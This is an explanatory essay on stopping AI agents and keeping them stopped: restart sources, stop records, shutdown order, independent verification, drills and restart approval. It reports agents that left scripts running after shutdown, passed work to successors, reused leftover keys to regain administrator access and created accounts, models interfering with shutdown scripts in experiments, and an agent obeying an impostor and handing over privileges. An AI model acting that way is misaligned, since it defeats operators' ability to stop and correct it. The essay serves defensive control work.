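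Developers can make leftover background tasks easier to find by having a separate program start all of them. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent with such a program, which records whether each task is running, completed, failed or forcefully stopped. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a setting under which an agent loses its access, scheduled jobs and entry points once it completes its task. The same clean-up would be useful after a deliberate stop, when the agent may not have had a chance to do it itself.

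### What outlived the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of the agents' work continued after the agents themselves had stopped. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that set up scripts before submitting their answers. The evaluation shut each agent down after it submitted, and some of the scripts then sent information to the agents' shared message board. Another agent passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so that the new agent could take over its research.

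The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts and expect that some errors remain.

OpenAI's technical report adds that on July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. During the clean-up, responders ended six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use.

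In these events, no stopped agent started itself again. Material that other agents could use survived, as did one model version that the first shutdown had missed. If an operator had killed only the original agents' processes, the scripts, accounts and keys would have remained.

### Why an agent might act against a stop

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent to earn one point for every invoice it pays. It has 100 invoices left and expects a 5% chance that someone will stop it before it pays any. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 95 points. If it disables the switch, it can expect 100 points minus any it loses through the effort, so disabling the switch raises its expected score as long as the effort takes away fewer than five points.

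Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper *Corrigibility* calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it despite this incentive. A corrigible agent has to do four things:

- tolerate or assist people's attempts to change it or turn it off
- refrain from deceiving or manipulating them
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems

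Under the last requirement, an agent should create successors and subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands. The invoice agent can break this rule by accident. If the job it scheduled for Thursday starts a new session without reading the stop record, the agent has in effect created a successor that ignores the stop.

*Corrigibility* examines one possible remedy, compensating the agent for being stopped. In the invoice example, the agent would receive 100 points whether or not anyone used the switch, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. But it would also gain nothing by maintaining the switch or giving its helpers one. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements.

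An agent can also learn from experience to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns more reward. Whenever it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets outside, so it may learn to stay indoors even though its owner wants the boxes fetched.

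Whether interruptions distort what an agent learns depends on the learning method. In Q-learning, an action's estimated value depends on the best move available afterwards, even if a person forced a different one, so interruptions don't distort what the agent learns in the long run. Sarsa, a related method, uses the move that actually followed, which may be an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their result is about what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it doesn't cover a language model that reads about a coming shutdown and reasons about it.

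### Experiments on shutdown resistance

In a paper revised in January 2026, Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked through a series of simple problems. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers recorded whether the model let the script run or interfered with it to finish the problems.

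Several models sometimes interfered, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models that now have successors. The highest rate was 97%, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Rates differed greatly between models and changed with the wording. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

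Schlatter and colleagues built the experiment around a direct conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, so the 97% figure is not an estimate of how often agents resist real shutdowns. The models also knew about the shutdown in advance and still had time to act. If an operator kills an agent without warning, the agent can't act before it stops, although it may read about the stop in its session log if something restarts it.

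*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would result in an existential catastrophe. It treats the work of Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive assessment so far, and argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of how common resistance is, but anyone running a model that does resist still has to plan for it.

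*ShutdownMod* (2026) warns that results from a few scenarios may not apply to other fields, and that models may recognise a familiar test and behave differently. It proposes adding a verifiable shutdown mechanism to existing agent benchmarks, with six kinds of interruption modelled on real deployments. A company could use such a test to choose between models, but it would still need to control what the agent can change, even if the model scored well.

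### Keeping restart settings out of the agent's reach

A model can act only through the programs that carry out its requests. If none of those programs can change a restart setting, the agent can't change it either, whether through carelessness or in order to resist. The company should therefore keep restart settings, schedules and stop records outside the agent's write access. For the invoice agent, it could divide the permissions as follows:

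| System | What the agent and its harness need | What they should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Nothing | Create or change Deployments, Jobs and CronJobs |
| Queue | Receive invoices and delete finished ones | Add invoices or return old ones |
| Workflow engine | Start a payment and record its steps | Reset or restart a closed payment |
| Configuration repository | Nothing | Change files |
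| Stop service | Read the record and register as a running copy | Change or delete a stop |

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights on their machines.

OpenAI is applying the same principle to networks. Its plan after the Hugging Face incident includes controls to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

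Permissions don't help if an agent gains administrator access to the system that enforces them, as agents did at OpenAI. The stop service and the payment gateway should therefore run outside the agent's cluster, with their credentials kept out of it too. The gateway's fence can then still block payments from an agent that has taken control of its own orchestrator.

### Agents that have to restart services

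Some agents need to restart software or schedule work in order to be useful. A coding agent may have to restart a web server to test a change, and the invoice agent may have a good reason to schedule a supplier's payment for Thursday. If the company forbids all restarts and scheduling by agents, engineers will have to do that work by hand, or they may give the agent broad permissions to save time.

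The company can instead let the agent submit requests to a separate component, a broker, that alone has the right to start and schedule things. When the invoice agent requests a job for Thursday, the broker would:

1. Check that this agent may schedule this kind of job.
2. Refuse if the request would change the restart settings of the agent, its harness or the broker itself.
3. Read the stop record and refuse if a stop covers the agent or the work.
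4. Save the job with the agent's name, the task and an expiry date.
5. Read the stop record again on Thursday, just before starting the job.

The last check matters most in this example, because no stop existed when the agent made the request on Monday. The saved details also give the operator a list of everything the agent has scheduled, so the operator can cancel it all without searching every machine. The broker can combine the last check and the start in one atomic operation, as the harness does when it registers a replica.

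The broker adds a point of failure, since the agent can't restart the web server while the broker is down. On a test machine, a developer could reasonably let a coding agent restart a few named services without the broker, as long as none of them can start the agent.

The broker works only if the agent has no other way to start things. An agent that runs under its user's own account on a laptop can usually edit the same startup settings and schedules as the user, so it could bypass the broker without meaning to. To prevent this, the user would have to give the agent a separate account or a virtual machine, which would make it less convenient to let the agent work on personal files.

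## Carrying out a stop and checking that it holds

To stop the invoice agent for good, an operator has to deal with the orchestrator, the queue, the workflow engine, the schedule and anything the agent has set up for itself. Even with a script, this can take several minutes. In that time, a restart source the operator hasn't reached can undo earlier steps, so the order matters.

### The order of a shutdown

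| Step | For the invoice agent | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the stop record | Store the stop under epoch 8 | If the shutdown fails halfway, the decision survives |
| 2. Freeze new authority | Refuse lease renewals, new credentials and new scheduled jobs, and set the payment gateway to refuse epoch 7 | The agent can't add restart sources while the operator removes the existing ones |
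| 3. Disable restart sources, outermost first | Pause the synchronisation tool, then the schedule and any autoscaler | An outer source can switch an inner one back on |
| 4. Cancel tasks and delegated work | Cancel open payments and helper agents' runs, and set waiting invoices aside | Some cancellations work only while the agent's programs are running |
| 5. End the processes | Set the Deployment to zero replicas | Little is left that could replace them |
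| 6. Inspect | Look for remaining processes, tasks and access | A command can report success without having worked |
| 7. Observe | Watch until every remaining timer has run out | Inspection can miss a restart source that nobody knew about |

In step 3, the operator turns off the synchronisation tool before the nightly schedule because the tool could otherwise turn the schedule back on. If another application manages the tool's settings, the operator has to start with that application.

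The Deployment is also a restart source, but disabling it ends its pods. The operator leaves it running until step 5 because Temporal's cancel requests and Celery's revocations need running workers. An operator who uses Temporal's terminate command, which needs no workers, can end the processes first.

After step 5, the operator has to return to the queue once its 15-minute timeout expires and set aside the invoice that each replica was handling, because those invoices stay hidden until then.

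The agent keeps running during the first four steps. This is acceptable for the invoice agent because the gateway rejects its payments from step 2 onwards. Its other credentials still work, so the cancellation code can mark half-finished invoices in the accounts.

### Delegated work and tasks that begin when an agent stops

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes coordinated shutdown, a similar procedure for agents under test. The test environment records all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions behind them. When the test reaches a stopping condition, a shutdown controller uses these records to find related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work.

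The shutdown covers the agents under test, the agents that help run the test, and any programs that either group has started. If another agent has started work using information from a stopped agent, the controller may have to stop that work too. The agents must not be able to change the records or the controller.

Stopping an agent can also start new work. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Suppose the invoice company had a standby copy in another data center that started paying suppliers after three minutes without a signal. If the operator stopped the three replicas at 14:00, the standby would take over at 14:03. The controller therefore has to disable the waiting task before it stops the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over first.

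When the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones. It also may be unable to reverse effects outside the test environment, such as a change to another organisation's system. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes coordinated shutdown as a design pattern but reports no test of it, so it is still unknown how well such records work in practice.

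### Government guidance on termination and persistence

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

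Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The agencies recommend that organisations build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, write a policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce that policy automatically. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover failed controls, and monitors that go down or are tampered with. An operator who can no longer see what an agent is doing may therefore have to stop it even if there is no sign of harm.

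The agencies recommend that organisations identify, map and restrict the mechanisms by which an agent could keep operating, especially channels for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or running the model without monitoring. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary in National Law Review, gives the examples of malicious code that relaunches and code planted to reopen access later. An orchestrator can bring an agent back just as effectively without being malicious, so a company should also map its own restart sources.

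According to National Law Review, after an incident the organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. It should also revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. Pausing similar agents makes sense when they share a model or a harness, because the same fault may affect them all.

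The definition of a control incident leaves out some cases where a company would still need to stop an agent. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so the case doesn't count as a control incident. The steps for stopping the agent are the same as they would be in a control incident.

### When to cut access first

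The orderly sequence is too slow if the agent can do serious harm before step 5. Suppose the invoice agent is sending suppliers' bank details to an unknown address at 50 records a minute. The payment gateway doesn't cover these messages, so if the first four steps take eight minutes, the agent can send 400 records. Cutting its access first might leave a few half-finished invoices to sort out by hand, which is far less harmful than the leak. An operator should also cut access first if someone has stolen the agent's keys, or if the agent is restoring settings as fast as the operator changes them.

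Cutting the network immediately stops the agent's outside connections and leaves the process in memory for examination. But it keeps cancel requests from reaching the agent and can trigger a task that starts when the agent's signal stops. Participants at a NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

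Revoking an agent's credentials works even on copies of the agent that the operator doesn't know about, but only if the services enforce it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* warns that a password reset doesn't end open sessions, so the operator has to revoke those as well. It also describes an attack on the hosting company Zeabur, in which staff replaced a key during the incident. The next scheduled backup included the new key, and the attacker read it there and used it a few hours later. An operator should therefore revoke an agent's old key immediately, but issue a new one only after checking that the agent can't read any place where it will be stored.

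Emergency cuts can also interrupt services that other people need. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* reports that backup and restore functions were temporarily unavailable when the software supplier ConnectWise disabled compromised connections to its customers' cloud accounts. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to decide beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what they would lose by doing nothing.

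The duty operator also needs advance permission to cut the agent off. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. A manager's approval could therefore come too late. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has urged advance authorisation for responding to attacks that use AI agents. The same reasoning applies to a company's own agents.

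Commercial products now combine several of these actions. The security company CrowdStrike claims its AI Kill Switch can end an agent, block it from launching again and cut off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Blocking a launch also might not remove the agent's invoices from a queue, where a different copy could find them.

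An emergency cut changes the order of the steps, but all of them are still necessary. If possible, one script should write the stop record and cut access at the same time. The operator then completes the remaining steps, because the restart sources are still active.

### Evidence to save before it disappears

Several shutdown steps destroy information. Ending a process erases its memory, deleting a pod usually erases the files inside its containers, and clearing a queue removes the messages that would show what the agent was about to do. Running the agent again may not recreate what was lost because, as ExecutiveGov notes, AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

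According to National Law Review, the government guidance recommends preserving model weights, checkpoints, environments and logs as far as an investigation needs them, including actions and tool calls that the controls rejected. The logs should have timestamps, resist tampering, and be complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did. A company that rents its model from a provider can't save the weights, but the invoice company could save:

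- the session logs and the exact versions of the model, harness and configuration
- the queue messages, workflow histories and scheduled jobs, before anyone changes them
- the records that the payment gateway and the bank keep of the agent's requests
- the memory and files of a running replica, if copying them doesn't delay an urgent stop

The bank's records are especially useful because the agent can't write to them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Mitiga's chief operating officer advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. He also recommends keeping audit logs for long enough, citing a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police, which went undetected for 72 days. By then, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident to examine.

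A disk image of the agent's machine, saved as evidence, contains the harness, its startup settings and perhaps working credentials. An investigator who boots the image may restart the agent, so the image should run only on an isolated machine with the agent's startup settings disabled.

### Inspection by an independent verifier

The program that carries out a stop can't reliably check whether the stop worked. If its list of delegated tasks omits one, it won't cancel that task, and a check based on the same list won't find it either. Lu therefore gives the check to an independent verifier, which looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that the agent no longer has access. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software can change the verifier's criteria or the records it uses.

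The verifier doesn't need to be as capable as the agent. A short program can check whether a process is running without understanding the task that the process was carrying out. For the invoice agent, it could check the following:

| What to look for | Where to look | A result that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | All clusters and machines, including test machines | No process runs while the kubelet waits before its next restart |
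| Pending tasks | The queue, including hidden messages, the workflow engine and all schedules | Celery shows a task as revoked while its message is still in the queue |
| Remaining access | Every gateway, with a harmless request under the old credential | One gateway refuses the request, but another missed the revocation |

The search for access has to include credentials that the agent created or received while it was running. In the ConnectWise case, the company could disable its own connections but couldn't establish what intruders had changed in each customer's account. Eurasia Review points out that an intruder may have added a new credential or given another account more rights, and either change would outlast the original connection. An agent with administrator rights could make the same changes.

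Lu's verifier records what it checked, the evidence and any unresolved findings. If the bank doesn't answer, for example, the verdict is "indeterminate", as in Zhu and Wang's procedure. A successful check confirms only the conditions the verifier examined. When a stop is urgent, the verifier should look for leftovers after the shutdown rather than delay it.

### How long to watch after a stop at 14:00

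Suppose a less careful operator sets the invoice agent to zero replicas at 14:00 and does nothing else. The operator doesn't know that a fourth copy is running on a test machine, with valid credentials but no invoice to work on. No payment has gone out by 14:10, so the operator reports that the agent has stopped.

Those ten quiet minutes prove little, because none of the remaining timers had run out:

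| Restart source | When it can act |
|---|---|
| Queue | By 14:15, it offers an unfinished invoice to the fourth copy |
| Workflow engine | By 15:00, it retries an interrupted payment |
| Schedule | At 02:00, it starts a new run |

Let T be the longest time after the stop at which a restart source can act, and d the longest time a restarted copy can then run before it does something the operator would notice. A quiet period of length W rules out that source only if:

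W > T + d

To rule out several sources, the operator has to use the largest T among them. The schedule acts at 02:00, 12 hours after the stop. If a restarted copy can take up to ten minutes to attempt a payment, the operator has to watch until after 02:10.

The operator can shorten the wait by inspecting and disabling the longest timers. If the operator suspends the schedule, the longest remaining timer is the workflow engine's, and the wait ends at 15:10. If the operator also terminates the open payments, only the queue's timer is left, and the wait ends at 14:25. The operator should therefore either observe for longer than the longest timer or inspect that timer and disable it.

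The values of T should come from the current configuration, not from memory, because a worker may have extended a queue timeout by several hours. A failed retry also starts a new timer. If the workflow engine retries a payment at 14:50 and the retry fails, the next attempt may come as late as 15:50.

Some restart sources have no timer. They restart the agent when a machine reboots, an engineer restores a backup, a colleague merges a configuration change, or a disconnected machine reconnects. If that event hasn't happened, the operator can't rule these sources out by watching, however long the agent stays stopped. The operator has to find them by inspection, and the company can test them in advance.

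During the wait, the operator should watch for new processes, deliveries from the queue, requests to the model's provider and refusals at the payment gateway, as well as completed payments. Any of these can reveal a restart before a payment completes. If the gateway rejects a payment under epoch 7 at 14:20, something is still running even though no money has moved.

### A drill with two sides

Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has no access and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that agents should pass this drill before they receive any system access, and that it should cover agents working as a team. A team drill can show whether one agent finishes a job that another agent had begun before it was stopped.

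A shutdown drill needs to check that the agent restarts after an induced crash and stays off after a deliberate stop. If the drill tested only stopping, an agent with broken crash recovery would pass every time. The company would discover the fault after the next real crash, and might respond by loosening the controls that keep a stopped agent from restarting.

The company can test both crash recovery and deliberate shutdown in a test environment with a simulated bank. To test crash recovery, a tester causes a failure without writing a stop record. To test the shutdown, the operator carries it out in full, and the tester then causes the same failure.

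| Event | Required result after a crash | Required result after a deliberate stop |
|---|---|---|
| A tester kills a replica's process with SIGKILL | A replacement finishes the invoice and pays it once | No copy takes an invoice |
| A machine reboots | The agent starts again | The agent does no work |
| The orchestrator's controllers and the synchronisation tool restart | Three replicas are running | The number of replicas stays at zero |
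| An engineer restores a backup from before the event | Open payments continue without duplicates | The restored payments don't continue |
| A replica returns after losing its connection | It gets a new lease and works | It gets no lease, and the gateway refuses its payments |

For the first event on the stop side, the tester has to start a stray replica after the shutdown, because no replica should be left to kill. For the last event, the tester disconnects the machine before the stop and reconnects it afterwards. Its replica then still has epoch 7 and has missed every instruction.

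The tester should vary the moment of the crash or stop, because a replica that is waiting for work behaves differently from one that has just sent a request to the bank. Some drills should also interrupt the operator's script between recording the stop and ending the processes. A stop drill passes only if the agent stays idle for longer than the longest timer. A payment that the gateway refuses normally counts as a failed drill, even though the fence worked, because a copy that should have stayed idle tried to act. The exception is a replica that returns after losing its connection. It missed the stop and may still send a payment it had already prepared, so that drill passes if the gateway refuses the payment.

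Each of these drills takes more than 12 hours if the tester waits for the 02:00 run. In most of them, the tester can move the run to shortly after the stop, but a few drills should keep the real timers in case shortening them hides a fault.

### What 30 clean drills can show

Suppose a stop fails with probability p, and the company runs n independent drills. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

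(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a company runs 30 shutdown drills and every stop succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, or more precisely 9.5%. If stops really did fail 10% of the time, about one in 24 sets of 30 drills would still have no failures. To bring the bound down to 1%, the company would need about 300 drills without a failure.

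The true failure rate may be far lower than the 10% bound, but the company can't rule out a rate of 10% from these drills alone. With two deliberate stops a year, that rate would mean one failed stop every five years on average.

The bound applies only to the mix of events in the drills. If the company divides its 30 drills equally among the five events in the table, each event has only six. Six successes after restored backups are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% for that event, so it could have a serious weakness even though the overall figure is 10%.

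The drills also have to be independent. If a wrong setting makes the agent return after every reboot, one reboot drill will reveal it and 29 more will add nothing. If the agent returns only when a reboot coincides with a synchronisation, 30 drills at a quiet time of day may all miss it. The company learns more by varying the machine, timing and type of work than by repeating the same test.

If one drill in 30 fails, the upper bound rises to about 15%. Once engineers fix the cause, they need new drills, because the old ones tested a different system. They also need new drills after a change to a restart policy, a queue timeout or the harness. Lu likewise requires renewed checks whenever the relevant configuration changes.

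## Deciding who may start the agent again

Once an agent stays off after a deliberate shutdown, the company has to decide who may restart it and in what state. Factories have had rules for restarting machines for decades, because a machine that starts unexpectedly can injure the person repairing it.

### Reset and restart on industrial machines

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. iTeh's *Safety of machinery* summarises its central rule: the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine, which takes a separate command. ISO (2006) lists the addition of the manual reset requirement among the significant changes in the second edition.

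Software often combines lifting a stop with restarting the work. For example, lifting a CronJob's suspension can start a missed run at once. At the invoice company, lifting the stop should only store a permission under epoch 9, and the operator should then raise the number of replicas separately. If idle replicas are already waiting for that permission, they will start paying invoices as soon as it appears, so the operator should check that the number of replicas is still zero before lifting the stop.

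A reset also has to follow an inspection. IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, tells users to find out why someone pressed the button and confirm that the machine is safe before they reset it. According to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a person may reset the stop only at the device that triggered it, even if the plant has a central control room. An engineer who lifts an agent's stop from a phone notification is also working remotely, so the approval screen should at least show the stop record and the verifier's findings.

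A related standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its moving parts lose power immediately | Killing the process or cutting its network access |
| 1 | It stops under control and then loses power | Cancelling tasks, then ending processes and credentials |
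| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power | Pausing a run while the process and credentials stay live |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. The same restriction makes sense for agents, because a paused agent with valid credentials needs only one command to continue.

### Locks that only their owner may remove

The emergency stop rules require a deliberate reset but don't specify who has the authority to restart the machine, while US rules for maintenance work do. Under *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a regulation of the US workplace safety agency OSHA (29 CFR 1910.147), a worker who services a machine puts a lock on the switch or valve that cuts off its energy. Before the machine restarts, workers inspect it and make sure everyone is clear, and then each worker removes their own lock.

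If that worker isn't available, the employer may remove the lock under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the worker has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure that they know about the removal before they resume work. The invoice company could adopt almost the same rule. The duty operator who stopped the agent would lift the stop once its recorded condition is met. If the operator is on leave, a named deputy could lift it after trying to reach them.

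When several people work on one machine, each attaches a personal lock to a shared lockbox, and the machine can't start until the last lock is off. A stop service should likewise refuse to issue a permission while anyone's stop is still open. Suppose the operator stops the invoice agent over a fraudulent supplier, and a security engineer separately stops it over a leaked key. If the operator's permission to restart the agent receives the next epoch, it overrides the engineer's stop as well as the operator's own.

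OSHA also allows workers to remove their locks briefly to test a machine, as long as they shut off the energy and put the locks back on before continuing the repair. Similarly, an engineer could let the agent process ten test invoices against a simulated bank, after which the stop would apply again.

Where a lock isn't possible, workers may use a warning tag, but OSHA cautions that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". A note on a Deployment is like one of these tags, while the payment gateway's fence is closer to a lock.

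### Where the comparison with machines fails

A factory machine is in one place, and its maintainers can list the cables and pipes that supply it, but an agent can start from a copy on a computer that nobody listed. Unlike a padlock that keeps a factory machine off, the record that an agent was stopped can be erased by restoring a backup.

The lock also works because the worker whose hands are inside the press holds the key, and nobody has a stronger reason to keep the press off. If the invoice agent pays the wrong accounts, suppliers lose money, but they have no lock on the agent. The company has to protect them some other way, for example by requiring the supplier to confirm its bank details before anyone restarts the agent.

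Finally, a repaired machine doesn't remember the fault. An agent may restart with the same text in its session that made it go wrong.

### Stops that last and stops that expire

The US aviation regulator set no end date when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Perez points out that the grounding ended in November 2020 because the regulator had by then specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. However, Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI infrastructure, such as data centers, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

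An expiry date is useful when an authority halts someone else's business, because the authority loses little from the halt and the expiry makes it justify the order again. A company that stops its own agent already has a reason to restart it, so it doesn't need an expiry date. If its stop expired at midnight on Friday and nobody had fixed the problem, the agent would resume paying the fraudulent account over the weekend.

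A stop without an end date can be forgotten, though. With the earlier invented figures, downtime costs $1 a minute, or $1,440 a day, so after a week the stop has cost as much as the $10,000 unwanted restart it prevents. The company can attach a review date to the stop. When that date passes, the agent stays down, and the stop service alerts the operator and the finance lead every day until one of them decides what to do.

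### One approver or two

Suppose that one in five requests to restart the invoice agent comes before engineers have fixed the fault, and that an approver misses this one time in ten. With one approver, the average loss per request is:

0.2 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $200

If a second approver checks independently and just as carefully, the average loss falls to $20. The second approval saves $180, so it is worth waiting up to three hours for it. If the second approver mostly trusts the first and catches only half of the remaining errors, the saving is $100, and it is worth waiting less than two hours. The two approvers should therefore check different things. For example, an engineer could confirm the repair while the finance lead confirms the supplier's details.

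Stopping the agent should take only one person. After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted a rule that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. Restarting an agent that only drafts replies probably needs only one approver too. The approver should never be the agent itself or a program that repairs crashes.

### Continuing from the checkpoint or starting afresh

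A checkpoint saves finished work, but it can also bring back the cause of the stop.

| What the checkpoint may contain | How it can repeat the harm |
|---|---|
| The conversation | The model rereads an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice |
| Summaries and notes by the agent | They give the false bank account as a fact, without its source |
| Stored model replies | A workflow engine reuses the wrong decision without a new request to the model |
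| Approvals | They cover a payment whose circumstances have changed |
| Unfinished plans | The agent continues with the step that the operator interrupted |

Deleting the fraudulent invoice from the conversation may not be enough. If the harness has replaced older messages with a summary, the summary can still contain the false account number.

An engineer could restart the agent from a checkpoint saved before the fault. If the agent read the invoice on Monday at 09:00 and the operator stopped it on Wednesday at 10:05, a checkpoint from Monday at 08:55 does not contain the false instruction. But it also lacks the record of two days of legitimate payments, so the agent may make them again. A fresh session would lack that record too.

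The safer method is to start the agent afresh with a list of what has already happened, taken from the bank's records, not the agent's notes. A person or a simple program sorts the open invoices into paid, unpaid and unclear. The agent receives only the unpaid ones, and a person settles the unclear ones.

Even a new session can carry over problems from the old one. Many agents load long-term notes and standing instructions at every start, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit theirs. Before the restart, an engineer should replace these files with versions that someone has reviewed.

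Continuing from the checkpoint is reasonable when the reason for the stop was unrelated to the agent's state, such as when the bank was closed for maintenance or someone stopped the wrong agent. Even then, the agent should ask again for the approvals it had before the stop.

### What a stop leaves behind

In July 2013, a railway engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, and 47 people died. Perez uses the disaster to show that rules for stopping a system also have to cover the state it is left in.

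An agent stopped partway through a task can leave the same kind of hazard on a smaller scale. If a coding agent turns off a server's backups for an upgrade and an operator stops it before it turns them back on, the server runs without backups while the agent is stopped. The invoice agent might leave money reserved at the bank, or a payment that the bank has made but the accounts don't show. The operator therefore needs a list of what the agent left unfinished and someone to resolve each item by hand, because waiting for the agent to do it puts pressure on the approvers to restart it early.

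Some losses continue after the service returns. Perez cites the six-month halt to deepwater drilling that the US government imposed after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Similarly, a supplier that stops delivering because the invoice company hasn't paid may not come back when payments resume.

### Mistaken and forged stops

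The easier it is to stop something, the more often people will stop it without cause. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

For agents, a forged stop command can be worse than a delay. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. It had judged his identity mainly by the name and the tone of the conversation.

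The agent also did far more than stop. The stranger could have used the administrative rights to lock out the owner and restart the agent for his own purposes. A stop command should therefore never delete data or transfer rights, and the model shouldn't decide whether the command is genuine. The operator should send the command to the stop service, which checks the operator's account and authority before stopping the agent.

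Strict checks can delay a real emergency stop, for example if the duty operator can't log in. A possible compromise is to copy current British train carriages, where an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, instead of applying the brakes. The invoice company could let any employee pause payments for 15 minutes, during which the duty operator either makes the stop permanent or lets the agent continue. A false pause would cost about $15. The company would have to limit how often one person could use it, or a prankster could keep the agent down all day.

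When someone reports that a lasting stop was a mistake, the stop service should check their identity at least as strictly as it checked the person who issued the stop, because an impostor could make the same claim.

### When downtime itself does harm

Requiring a person's approval after every failure would be a mistake. The invoice agent in the earlier example crashes 998 times a year, so someone would have to approve nearly three restarts a day, almost all of them harmless. Perez notes that people's attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. When a restart after a deliberate stop came up for approval, the approver would probably click "yes" from habit.

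Even a short wait before restarting some agents is dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to watch patients' alarms at night and call nurses. This agent should restart immediately after a crash, because a needless restart might repeat a call, but a patient could die during ten minutes of downtime.

An agent that was deliberately stopped has to stay stopped even in a hospital, so the hospital needs something else to do the agent's work, such as an earlier version of the agent, a simpler program or extra staff. Perez proposes that the law require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service while an AI system is down.

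OSHA's rules contain an exception that is useful when no substitute exists. Workers may weld on a pressurised gas or water pipeline without locking it out if the employer demonstrates that continuous service is essential and a shutdown is impractical. They must also follow documented procedures and use special equipment that protects them. By analogy, the hospital might keep a faulty agent running with permission to call nurses but not to silence an alarm.

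### What the law requires

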